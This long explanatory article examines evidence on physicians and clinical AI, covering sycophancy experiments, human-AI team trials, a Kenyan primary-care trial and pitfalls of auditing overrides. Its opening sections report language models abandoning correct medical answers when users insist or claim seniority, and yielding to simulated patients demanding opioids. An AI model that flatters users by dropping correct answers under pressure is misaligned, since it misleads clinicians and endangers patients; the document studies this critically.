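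Repeated pressure from a senior doctor had the largest effect. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) challenged nine models three times in a row. GPT-4o gave up 16% of its correct answers when the user just kept asking it to check, and 96% when the user was a "Chief of Medicine" who disagreed. Initial accuracy was a poor predictor of which models would keep their correct answers. Two models that both began with 93% to 94% of answers correct kept 92% and 58% of those answers under pressure. Larger models weren't always more resistant either. A small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 kept a greater share of its correct answers than a larger one.

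Models that read images have the same weakness. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models*, a review, describes a test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed 46% of its correct answers and GPT-4.1 reversed 59%. Posing as a senior physician was the most effective way to cause a reversal. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed 20 LLMs for scans and drugs such as opioids, and the models gave in between 0 and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

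*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) points out that earlier experiments with physician users did not vary how wrong the user was. That matters because a model might reject an absurd claim but accept one that is almost right, and a physician's mistakes are more likely to be almost right.

### Giving up right answers and wrong ones

These results come from attempts to push models away from correct answers, so an AI that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. A physician also needs the AI to change its answer when she is right.

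Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked at both right and wrong answers in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with four increasingly forceful replies, from mild confusion to open doubt about the AI's credibility. The user had no stated expertise. On diagnostic questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 94% of its first answers to the end, GPT-5 kept 83% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed more than half of its diagnoses after the mildest reply.

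On research questions answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", GPT-5 changed 88% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. GPT-4.1 changed about 98% and 87%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that changed its wrong answers at a higher rate than its right ones.

Kim and colleagues conclude that most models defend their mistakes more firmly than their correct answers. They also noticed that OpenAI's models tended to choose "maybe" and stick to it, which could be another explanation for the result. A noncommittal answer is hard to argue against, so if "maybe" was usually wrong, the models would seem to defend wrong answers more firmly than right ones. A model that abandons a wrong answer also hasn't necessarily corrected it, because with three options it may switch to the other wrong answer.

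*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring corrections. The researchers gave 17 models clinical questions, each with a wrong option and "none of the above". When a model correctly chose "none of the above", they offered it another option, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and asked whether it would switch. The table gives results for four models on one of the three sets of questions.

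| Model | Right suggestions adopted | Wrong suggestions adopted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.9% | 20.1% | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.4% | 53.0% | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.4% | 59.7% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 47.2% | 47.2% | 1.0 |

The ratio shows how much a physician could learn from the AI's acceptance of her suggestion. If Qwen3 32B accepts it, she has learned nothing. GPT-4o accepted slightly more right suggestions than GPT-5.2, but it also accepted more than half of the wrong ones, so comparing the two models only on right suggestions would be misleading.

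The suggestions came without any argument or claim of authority, so the experiment provides little evidence of how these models would respond to a physician who gave her reasons. Developers have since released newer models, whose rates could be quite different.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models not to change their position just to agree with a user, and to give the same facts however the user phrases the question. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to disagree with experts when it has good reason to.

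Under either policy, the AI should not drop a correct answer just because the person disagreeing is a physician. But these policies are goals, and the experiments show that models can fall well short of them. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 before it published the constitution, so repeating Kim's test on later Claude models would help show whether their behaviour has improved.

### A physician with an outdated rule

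An example helps show what counts as a good reason. A man with suspected bacterial meningitis has just received Ringer's lactate, an intravenous fluid that contains calcium. The AI recommends giving the antibiotic ceftriaxone at once. The physician replies that ceftriaxone has to wait until 48 hours after any calcium-containing fluid, because the two can form crystals.

The FDA issued that advice in 2007 after reports of deaths in newborns. In 2009 it dropped the 48-hour wait for patients older than 28 days, as long as staff flush the line between the two infusions.

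If the AI holds its view, it should begin by saying that the man can have ceftriaxone now. It should identify the rule the physician remembers and explain when and why the FDA changed it, so that she can check the current label. It should add that the line must still be flushed first, that the two fluids must never run through it together, and that delaying treatment for meningitis could kill him. Kim and colleagues noticed that the models that held their position best tended to answer "Yes, but...", acknowledging the user's concern before restating their view, while Claude models tended to answer "Yes, and..." and often abandoned their view.

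Some new facts should change the AI's answer. If the patient is 20 days old and needs fluids containing calcium, ceftriaxone is unsafe and the AI should recommend a different antibiotic. If he has only one IV line and it carries a calcium infusion that can't be interrupted, he needs another line or another drug. If the physician knows of a warning issued after the AI's training ended, the AI should ask for it or look it up, and change its answer if she has remembered it correctly. Her 30 years of experience are a reason to check the label again, but they don't change its contents.

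In Everett's trial, the AI claimed that a patient had a fever, and a physician replied that the vignette didn't say so. The AI conceded that 99.6°F is not technically a fever. It was right to concede, because the physician had pointed to something it could verify in the text.

Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, propose a way to measure whether an AI responds to facts or to insistence. They present the same question in four versions, with and without a relevant new fact and with and without pressure. Suppose the AI puts the chance that ceftriaxone should be withheld at 5% at first, 35% if the physician simply insists, 90% if it learns that the patient is a newborn who needs calcium, and 95% if it gets both. The average effects, in percentage points, are:

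effect of the fact = ½ × [(90 − 5) + (95 − 35)] = 72.5

effect of the pressure = ½ × [(35 − 5) + (95 − 90)] = 17.5

A good adviser would shift its view a lot in response to the fact and not at all in response to the pressure. Guo and Cui tested mainly small models, and many of the differences between the models changed with the question format, so a score from one setting may not apply in another. They also found that instructing a model to resist pressure can make it move in the opposite direction from the pressure. Such an AI would become more certain that ceftriaxone was safe just because the physician had objected.

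## Whether a physician with an AI does better than either alone

A physician who accepts some wrong advice and rejects some correct advice may still do better with an AI than without one, while doing worse than the AI alone. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a physician who responded to advice as Goddard's GPs did would get about 897 right, compared with 880 on her own and 920 for the AI.

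The relevant comparison depends on the decision. A hospital that will keep a physician in charge regardless needs to know whether she does better with the AI than without it, while one considering letting the AI work alone needs to compare the physician and AI together with the AI alone.

### What the pooled studies found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, made both comparisons across 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, before most research on LLMs. The experiments covered many fields, and the participants included doctors, students and people recruited online. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the person or the AI alone,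 whichever was better.

That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from a team that used the same experimental design for several tasks. At identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. The difference may arise because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong.

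The results varied widely, and almost none of the variation was due to chance, so the average is a poor guide to any one system. The comparison also puts the pair at a slight disadvantage, because the researchers compared each pair with whichever member had scored higher, and the higher of two scores is partly luck. If a physician and an AI would each score 80% in the long run, and each measured score has a typical error of three points, the higher score will average about 81.7%. A pair that also scores 80% will therefore seem to do worse.

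*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the same studies, attributes the negative result to experiments designed with too little attention to human learning. People can hardly learn which cases an AI gets wrong without being told the right answers. But physicians often don't find them out either, so experiments without feedback may resemble clinical practice more than this objection implies.

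In medicine, Hindustan Times reports an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half of the pairs beat both members, and some did worse. Both figures are provisional because the article, an opinion piece by a physician, doesn't identify the analysis or describe how it selected studies, how much their results varied or how well they guarded against bias. "Fewer than half" is also less bad than it sounds, because if the physician, the AI and the pair were equally accurate in every study, the pair would come first in about a third of them by chance.

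The evidence on LLMs is more limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Only two had comparable scores for diagnosis and management. In those two combined, clinicians using an LLM scored 4.9 points higher than clinicians working alone (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 9.1). The prediction interval, which estimates where the result of a new study would fall, ran from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41, so a hospital can't infer much about its own physicians. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using it did not always do better than the AI.

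### Physicians who scored below the AI they were using

The most cited example is a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh of Stanford University and colleagues, who gave 50 physicians written cases and let some use GPT-4. Access did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning. Yet GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for the physicians who could use it, according to the medical reference service epocrates. The *JAMA* essay in favour of autonomous AI relies on this gap.

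The trial's main purpose was to compare physicians with and without GPT-4, and *AI Consilium* (2026) describes the result for GPT-4 alone as exploratory. The physicians could consult GPT-4 while writing their own answers, rather than checking a finished answer from it. They may have scored lower because they asked it poor questions, ignored good replies or left out reasoning that the graders rewarded, and only some of these failings are overrides.

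A later trial by the same team covered decisions about managing patients. This time GPT-4 raised physicians' scores, but the physicians took longer and still did not outperform GPT-4 alone.

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found that physicians were willing to change their answers after consulting GPT-4. Each of the 50 physicians watched a video of an actor describing a strange, tired feeling and slight breathlessness after a walk, looked at a heart tracing and answered four multiple-choice questions. After each answer, the physician saw GPT-4's advice or questioned it directly, and could then revise. The actor was a white man for half of the physicians and a Black woman for the rest. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who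 saw the Black woman.

Much of the improvement came from the first question, which only 12% of physicians initially answered correctly. The correct answer was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. GPT-4 had an advantage on this question because it received a written description of the patient that included the abnormality on the heart tracing, which the physicians had to spot themselves. Goh and colleagues think this mattered little, since the patient's risk category was the same either way.

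The study is good evidence that physicians will change a decision when an LLM disagrees, but it used a single patient and had no control group that reconsidered its answers without AI. It also doesn't show that physicians can tell good advice from bad, because GPT-4's prepared advice on the first question was correct. When the researchers repeated the question in May 2024, the newer version of ChatGPT sometimes recommended a stress test within two or three days. 62% of the physicians had first given that same wrong answer, so its advice would sometimes have confirmed their mistake.

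### Trials with newer systems

Newer trials more often find that AI helps physicians. In Everett's trial, AI helped whether it or the physician went first. But assisted physicians in these trials have still not matched the AI alone.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, gave 101 American generalist physicians six cases each, based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each physician wrote plans for two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource, including AI. Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources, but they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone.

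The transcripts suggest a reason. Physicians who used GPT-5.4 averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it per case and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. They also thought of appropriate steps that it had missed. Wu and colleagues calculate that if physicians had added all of its recommendations to their plans, the combined plans would have beaten both the physicians and GPT-5.4 as they had used it.

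Part of the gap may come from the scoring, though. The program that marked the plans often counted a step as missing if the physician had implied it without writing it down, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A physician might tell a patient to come back if the pain gets worse but leave that advice out of a plan written for a colleague.

A larger study of lung cancer, *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), collected 2,250 treatment plans from 250 physicians. Plans scored an average of 53 out of 100 without help, 61 with a search tool and 66 with an AI system that used the same reference material. The AI's own plans scored 19 points higher than those of the physicians it assisted and were shorter, so its lead did not come from writing more. The score measures how fully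 a plan covers the requirements that a panel of specialists set for each case, not what would happen to the patient. Some of the researchers work for the company that developed the AI.

### Whether physicians make a better AI worse

The trials above show that physicians often fail to use everything an AI offers, which is a narrower claim than the one in the *JAMA* essay. To show that a physician's review makes the AI's answers worse, researchers have to let physicians see those answers, record their final decisions and compare them with the unreviewed answers on the same cases. A trial in which the pair "did not outperform" the AI doesn't show that the pair is worse, because the trial may have been too small to find a difference in either direction.

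Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, came closer to a direct test. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered, then saw the answer and cited sources of CORA, an assistant built on an LLM, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts make it possible to sort all 736 first answers:

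| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician right at first** | 473 | 48 |
| **Physician wrong at first** | 171 | 44 |

CORA was therefore right 644 times, or 87.5%, about five percentage points more often than the physicians who had seen its answers. The physicians caught 31 of the 48 errors that only CORA had made. But they accepted only 110 of its 171 corrections and kept their wrong answers in the other 61 cases. In six more cases, they abandoned a right answer that matched CORA's.

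The physicians caught 31 of CORA's 48 errors (*a* = 0.65 in the earlier formula) and accepted 64% of its corrections (*b* = 0.64). At that rate of acceptance, they would have scored below CORA even if they had caught all 48 errors. To match CORA while catching 31, they would have had to accept more than 80% of its corrections.

The citations made physicians more willing to switch to CORA's answer, whether or not it was right. When physicians thought that at least one source supported CORA's answer, they accepted 77% of its corrections but also gave up 15 of their own 23 right answers. When they thought that no source did, they kept 23 of 25 right answers but accepted only 17 of 50 corrections. That scepticism was less prudent than it looks, because even in this group CORA was right twice as often as the physician when only one of them was right.

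So in this experiment, giving physicians the final say lowered accuracy. But the conditions favoured the AI. An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, so no physician could know a decisive fact that CORA lacked. The questions also came from public collections that the underlying model may have seen in training. On open-ended questions about newer cases, CORA scored 62% with a model from the same family, although the different format makes the two scores hard to compare.

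The physicians also started from their own answers. None of these trials tested a rule that physicians keep the AI's answer unless they have a specific reason to change it. Such a rule might have prevented many of the 61 errors. The evidence supports the essay's claim for tasks where the AI is clearly more accurate and has all the relevant information, but not yet for patients whom the physician can examine and question.

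### Better notes and similar outcomes in Kenya

All of these studies measured only the quality of decisions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of what happened to patients.

The Kenyan trial that Ranji cites against the *JAMA* essay is an exception. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial took place at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi with 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use AI Consult, an assistant built on GPT-4o, and 51 to use the same electronic record without it. Because they randomized clinicians instead of patients, no officer had to switch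 between working with and without AI.

AI Consult read the officer's notes during the visit and displayed a green, yellow or red signal, with red meaning a critical concern. Officers could accept, change or ignore its suggestions. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

A panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's response was justified only 28% of the time. These results suggest automation neglect more than automation bias, although the panel hadn't seen the patients.

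The officers' notes still improved. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of the panel approving the recorded diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds of it approving the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network, also linked a nearly identical tool to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

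The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing urgent care elsewhere or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher).

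The two results point in opposite directions because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the busiest one, officers with AI saw 1,088 of the 1,489 patients, while at another they saw 90 of 675. Suppose treatment normally fails for 1% of patients at one clinic and 3% at a second, and the AI cuts both rates by a quarter. If three quarters of the AI group attend the second clinic and three quarters of the control group attend the first, treatment will fail for about 1.9% of patients with AI and 1.5% without it, even though the AI helped at both clinics.

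The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it is too imprecise to establish a benefit. It corresponds to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

### How a better decision can fail to help the patient

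Even if decisions improve, outcomes may change little. About 98% of the patients in both groups had no treatment failure, so there were few failures for better decisions to prevent.

A correct diagnosis must also lead to treatment if it is to help the patient. Among patients whom officers newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, 36 of 153 in the control group and 23 of 132 in the AI group started treatment.

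The officers' notes may have improved more than their care of patients. The software let officers copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record, so the panel may have been partly grading the AI's text. Among patients with a fever, there was no significant difference in how often officers used antibiotics correctly.

Some benefits also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Njeri, a clinician at the clinics, who said that without the AI she would have missed a child's condition and sent him home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment, and the child may need surgery. Early diagnosis could matter a great deal to him, but if the condition would have caused no trouble for a month, the trial would have recorded the same outcome whether or not she had found it.

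These steps multiply. Let *i* be the share of patients whose treatment plan the AI improves, *t* the share of those who actually receive the better treatment, and *h* the share of those whose original treatment would have failed within 14 days. If the better treatment always works, the number of failures prevented among 1,000 patients is:

1,000 × *i* × *t* × *h*

If the AI improves 5% of plans, 60% of those patients receive the better treatment, and the original treatment would have failed for 10% of the patients whose treatment changed, the AI prevents three failures per 1,000 patients. The failure rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.7%. A trial would need about 63,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that change. With the allowance that Agweyu and colleagues made for similarities between patients of the same officer, it would need about 95,000, nearly ten times as many as they enrolled.

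A larger trial of the same design could show whether patients do better when their clinicians use AI, but not whether they would do better if the AI decided alone, because a clinician makes the final decision in both groups.

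## Why records of overrides do not show whether they helped

Counting how many of last year's overrides turned out well can badly mislead a hospital manager, even if every entry in the log is accurate. Hospitals already have what they need to make this count, since software can log each AI recommendation and what the physician did next, and the medical record describes what later happened to the patient. The count therefore looks like a cheaper substitute for a trial with 95,000 patients.

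### Reviewers who make the same mistake

Suppose an AI advises a brain scan for a man with sudden dizziness, in case he has had a stroke. The emergency physician examines him, finds nothing wrong and sends him home. Three colleagues later review the override by reading her notes, which describe a normal examination, and they agree with her. If she overlooked an abnormal eye movement, it won't be in the notes, so her colleagues can't discover the mistake.

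Shared errors like this can reverse a hospital's conclusion. Suppose physicians override the AI for 100 patients, and the AI was right about 60 of them. A panel recognises all 40 cases in which the physicians were right, but repeats their mistake in half of the other 60, so it sides with them 70 times. The hospital will believe that 70% of the overrides were correct, when only 40% were.

Experts may also disagree with one another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of 124 urology consultations in which an AI flagged possible problems. Three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts, but their agreement on which flags were meaningful was only slight to fair, so the AI's measured accuracy depended on whose judgement was used as the reference.

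The verdict can also depend on what the reviewers see. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, asked two radiologists to review 120 Norwegian mammograms that two AI systems had scored as highly suspicious, although none of the women had cancer. The radiologists rated 56 of the 60 mammograms shown with earlier ones for comparison as plainly negative, but only 35 of the 60 shown without them. They knew that all the women were healthy, so the gap might be even larger in an ordinary review. A panel without the earlier images could therefore question sound overrides.

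Few hospitals could convene a panel for every override, so some may turn to an LLM that grades decisions against a list of criteria. Abou Mrad and colleagues report several weaknesses in such AI judges. Across eight designs, the judges barely distinguished intact clinical notes from notes with a fact missing. In a test on children's care, they passed 89% to 100% of answers physicians had rated unsafe. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79%, so the error rate a hospital measures could depend heavily on how it words the instructions.

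Sometimes the reference standard depends on the decision it is used to judge. Suppose a hospital records sepsis whenever a physician has ordered blood cultures and started antibiotics, and the AI warns about two similar patients. One physician accepts the warning and does both, so her patient meets the definition and the warning seems right. Another overrides the warning and does neither, so her patient doesn't meet the definition and the override seems right too. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that clinicians' suspicions, tests and treatments influence which events a hospital records and when.

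### The patients nobody checks

Even a perfect test can't settle a disagreement if the patient never has it. In breast screening, a woman usually gets further tests only if someone decides to recall her. This selective testing, called partial verification, makes it hard to see the results of dismissing an AI's flags.

Suppose an AI flags 1,000 mammograms that radiologists had read as normal. A panel reviews them, recalls 100 of the women and dismisses the other 900 flags. It finds 20 cancers among the recalled women. The hospital now knows that 20% of the women it recalled had cancer, but not how many of the dismissed flags were right. Years later, follow-up finds nine cancers among the 900.

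| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recalled** | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| **Dismissed** | 9 | 891 | 900 |

The panel was right in 99% of its dismissals, but it missed nine of the 29 cancers the AI had flagged (31%). The first figure would be high almost whatever the panel did, because cancer is rare even among flagged women. If follow-up had found 45 missed cancers instead of nine, 95% of the dismissals would still have been right, although the panel would have missed 45 of 65 flagged cancers (69%).

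Whether the panel should have recalled all 900 women depends on the harm of a delayed diagnosis, *D*, and the harm of a needless recall, *h*. Recalling them would have avoided nine delays and caused 891 needless recalls, so it would have been better only if:

9*D* > 891*h*, or *D* > 99*h*

Dismissing all 900 was better than recalling them all if a delay is 30 times as bad as a needless recall, but worse if it is 150 times as bad. The right figure for *D* is higher for an aggressive tumour than for a slow-growing one.

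The panel could also have recalled some of the women rather than all or none. Suppose the 100 most suspicious of the dismissed scans contained six of the nine cancers. Recalling those 100 women would have meant 94 needless recalls, or about 16 for each cancer found. That would have been worthwhile if finding one cancer justifies 30 needless recalls. So the panel can be right to dismiss the 900 flags as a group and still be wrong to dismiss some of them.

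*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) reports very similar numbers from a real screening centre, where an AI flagged 1,345 extra mammograms for another look. Readers recalled 55 of the women and found 11 cancers, again 20%. They dismissed more than half of the extra cases after looking at earlier mammograms. The paper takes the speed and confidence of these dismissals as a sign that senior readers could assess the AI's opinion critically and maintain screening standards. But the 20% describes only the 55 women recalled. If 1% of the other 1,290 had cancer, as in the invented example, the readers dismissed about 13 cancers, more than the 11 they found.

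The same gap affects decisions about how sensitive the AI should be. In the study's simulation, a stricter setting would have flagged only 896 mammograms and still caught ten of the 11 cancers. But those 11 are the cancers that readers chose to pursue. The comparison leaves out any cancers among the women they dismissed, so the stricter setting may miss more than it appears to.

Follow-up can fill much of this gap, but it is slow. Martiniussen and colleagues called a high AI score a false positive only if the woman had two more negative screening rounds, which took up to six years. There is not yet a full count of later cancers among the women whose AI flags radiologists dismissed in Stockholm and in the German PRAIM study.

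Local records can also leave out the cancers that matter most, those that screening missed. When Warren and colleagues assembled their London data, both centres' systems listed fewer interval cancers than national figures implied, so the researchers added cases from other years. They also replaced women under 68 who had a normal mammogram and no later one to confirm it. A hospital that relied on its own files without these corrections would have counted too few missed cancers, and might have assumed that women who never came back were healthy.

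Follow-up can also err in the other direction, by counting cancers that were too small to find at the time or that lay somewhere other than where the AI had marked, as some did in London. A count of later cancers therefore needs a date limit and a record of each tumour's location.

### A simulation with recalls assigned at random

Researchers often try to avoid the wait by running an AI on old mammograms whose outcomes they already know. They can then see which women the AI would have flagged, but not how radiologists would have responded.

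Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell faced this problem in a simulation published in the *Journal of Medical Screening* in 2024. They used 108,970 consecutive mammograms from BreastScreen WA, the public programme in Western Australia, and replaced one of the two radiologists with an AI. In 20,120 cases, the AI and the remaining radiologist disagreed, but the archive had no third reader's decision because a third reader ruled only when the two original radiologists disagreed.

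The researchers therefore ran 1,000 simulations in which an imaginary third reader recalled women at random. They varied how likely this reader was to recall women whose cancers were found at screening, women whose cancers appeared between screenings, and women without cancer. The programme found 6.97 cancers per 1,000 screens. If the third reader recalled every woman with cancer, the rate would rise to 7.30, or about 36 more cancers in the whole group.

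An imperfect reader could erase that gain. Even if the reader recalled every woman whose cancer the original screening had found, she would have to recall at least 63% of the women with interval cancers for the chance of improving on the programme to exceed 95%. If she recalled only 80% of the women whose cancers screening had found, she would have to recall at least 91% of those with interval cancers. If the reader recalled more than 6.5% of the women without cancer, the programme's overall recall rate would rise above its actual 3.38%.

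In the London study, real readers did the arbitrating and kept only about 27% of the interval cancers that the AI or the first reader had flagged, which suggests that 63% would be hard to reach. The Australian programme used a different AI and different readers, but if its readers had behaved similarly, replacing a radiologist with the AI would probably not have found more cancers.

The results of other simulations also depend heavily on how their designers assume disagreements will be resolved. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (2026), a meta-analysis covering more than a million examinations, found that using AI as an independent reader had effects on recall rates ranging from a 20% fall to a 90% rise. The paper attributes this range to how often the AI and the radiologists disagreed and to the rule for settling their disagreements. For example, a woman might be recalled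 if either reader is suspicious, or only by consensus.

### When a warning prevents what it predicts

Treatment can also make a patient's outcome misleading. Suppose an AI warns that a woman on a hospital ward is about to develop sepsis. The physician gives her antibiotics, and she stays well. In the record, the warning is a false alarm, although it may have saved her life.

Now suppose the AI warns about 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Physicians act on 50 of the warnings, no better than if they had picked them by lot, so 20 of the treated patients were going to deteriorate. Treatment prevents this in 15 of them. The record will show:

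- among the 50 patients whose physicians accepted the warning, 5 deteriorated (10%)
- among the 50 whose physicians overrode it, 20 deteriorated (40%)

The warnings were right 40% of the time, whether physicians accepted or overrode them, but a manager might conclude that physicians accept the false warnings and override the true ones. The AI's positive predictive value, the share of its warnings that prove correct, also seems to be 25% instead of 40%, because only 25 of the 100 patients deteriorated.

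In a preprint, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured this effect in simulations. The better the AI was at prompting effective treatment, the less accurate it appeared, although its real accuracy had not changed. When it raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, its apparent positive predictive value was off by about 65% of the true value. Its apparent sensitivity, the share of patients heading for a bad outcome whom the AI identified, was off by about 40%. A hospital that relied on these figures might retrain or switch off a system that was helping patients.

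They propose a correction that adds back the bad outcomes that the AI prevented:

true positive predictive value = observed value + (outcomes prevented / number of warnings)

In the example, that is 25% + 15/100 = 40%. To use the formula, the hospital has to know that treatment prevented 15 cases. It can estimate that number from past patients only if it has recorded everything that influenced both who got treatment and how they fared. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption with the same data.

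The correction also assumes that the AI influences physicians only when it gives a warning. That may be wrong if physicians relax when it gives none, as the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment seem to have done. Patients without a warning would then do worse because of the AI, but the resulting errors would look like ordinary missed cases in the record.

In other situations, treatment decisions make the AI look better than it is. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. It uses an AI to predict who will live at least six months and treats only those patients. The AI correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to treatment, so the hospital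 withholds it from the patients radiotherapy would have helped.

Suppose that 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with it and 30% without it. When the hospital treats everyone, the two groups' survival rates are 20 points apart. After it adopts the AI and stops giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, the gap grows to 40 points. The AI then seems to separate the groups better, although 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

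A physician would be right to override this AI and treat a patient with a fast-growing tumour. If the patient survived, the record would show an error by the AI, and if enough physicians did the same, its accuracy would seem to fall. If they all followed the AI instead, more patients would die and its predictions would come true.

A hospital therefore can't tell much from a change in the AI's accuracy unless it knows how it treated patients before. If it used to treat nobody and now uses the AI to give an effective drug to high-risk patients, a fall in accuracy can be a sign of benefit. If it used to treat everyone and now withholds the drug from low-risk patients, those patients do worse, and the same fall is a sign of harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove these results for a simplified case with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated all of them or none. They also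 show that if an AI's probabilities match the outcomes both before and after a hospital adopts it, the AI hasn't changed those outcomes.

### What the physician saw and nobody recorded

Physicians often override an AI's advice because of something about the patient that may also affect the outcome. If patients fared differently when physicians followed the advice than when they overrode it, the difference may therefore come from the patients rather than the overrides.

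An AI might recommend admitting certain patients with chest pain, and physicians might send some of them home because they look well, walk easily and have someone to watch them. These patients would usually do better than the admitted patients wherever they spent the night. Another AI might recommend an operation that surgeons decline for patients who seem too frail to survive it. These patients are more likely to die than the others, whatever the surgeon decides. The table gives invented results for 100 patients in each group, including a last column that nobody could observe in practice.

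| Bad outcomes per 100 patients | Advice followed | Advice overridden | Overridden patients, if the physician had followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission for chest pain: serious complications | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| Operation: deaths | 10 | 20 | 25 |

Sending patients home caused two more complications per 100 patients than admission would have, even though it seems to halve the risk. Refusing to operate saved five lives per 100, even though it seems to double the death rate. A hospital that judged physicians by the first two columns would praise the harmful overrides and discourage the helpful ones.

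Statisticians can adjust for differences between patients, for example by comparing people of the same age with similar test results. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Disagreement*, consider such methods essential for comparing accepted and overridden advice. But statisticians can adjust only for differences that someone has recorded. If the surgeon refused to operate because the patient could hardly get out of his chair, and the record gives only his age and diagnosis, the adjusted comparison will still be wrong. The hospital's data are less likely to contain a physician's reason for knowing more than the AI when that reason is a strong one.

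Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models received only administrative data and the activity of the care team, with no laboratory results, vital signs or notes. These models performed nearly as well as published models that used the full record. This is indirect evidence that the actions of physicians and nurses carry a lot of information about how ill a patient is. The study doesn't show how much of that information is missing from the rest of the record, because a physician may order a test in response to a result that is also on file.

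A hospital could easily record some of the missing information, such as whether a radiologist had opened a woman's earlier mammograms. Those images often led radiologists to dismiss the AI's flags. It is much harder to record how ill a child looks. A menu of reasons for overriding would help a little, but "patient too frail" could describe someone who tires easily or someone close to death.

### What an override rate measures

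Because outcomes are so hard to interpret, a hospital might only count overrides. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts. Such a rate alone doesn't show that the software is poor or that clinicians are ignoring it, though managers often treat it as proof of one or the other.

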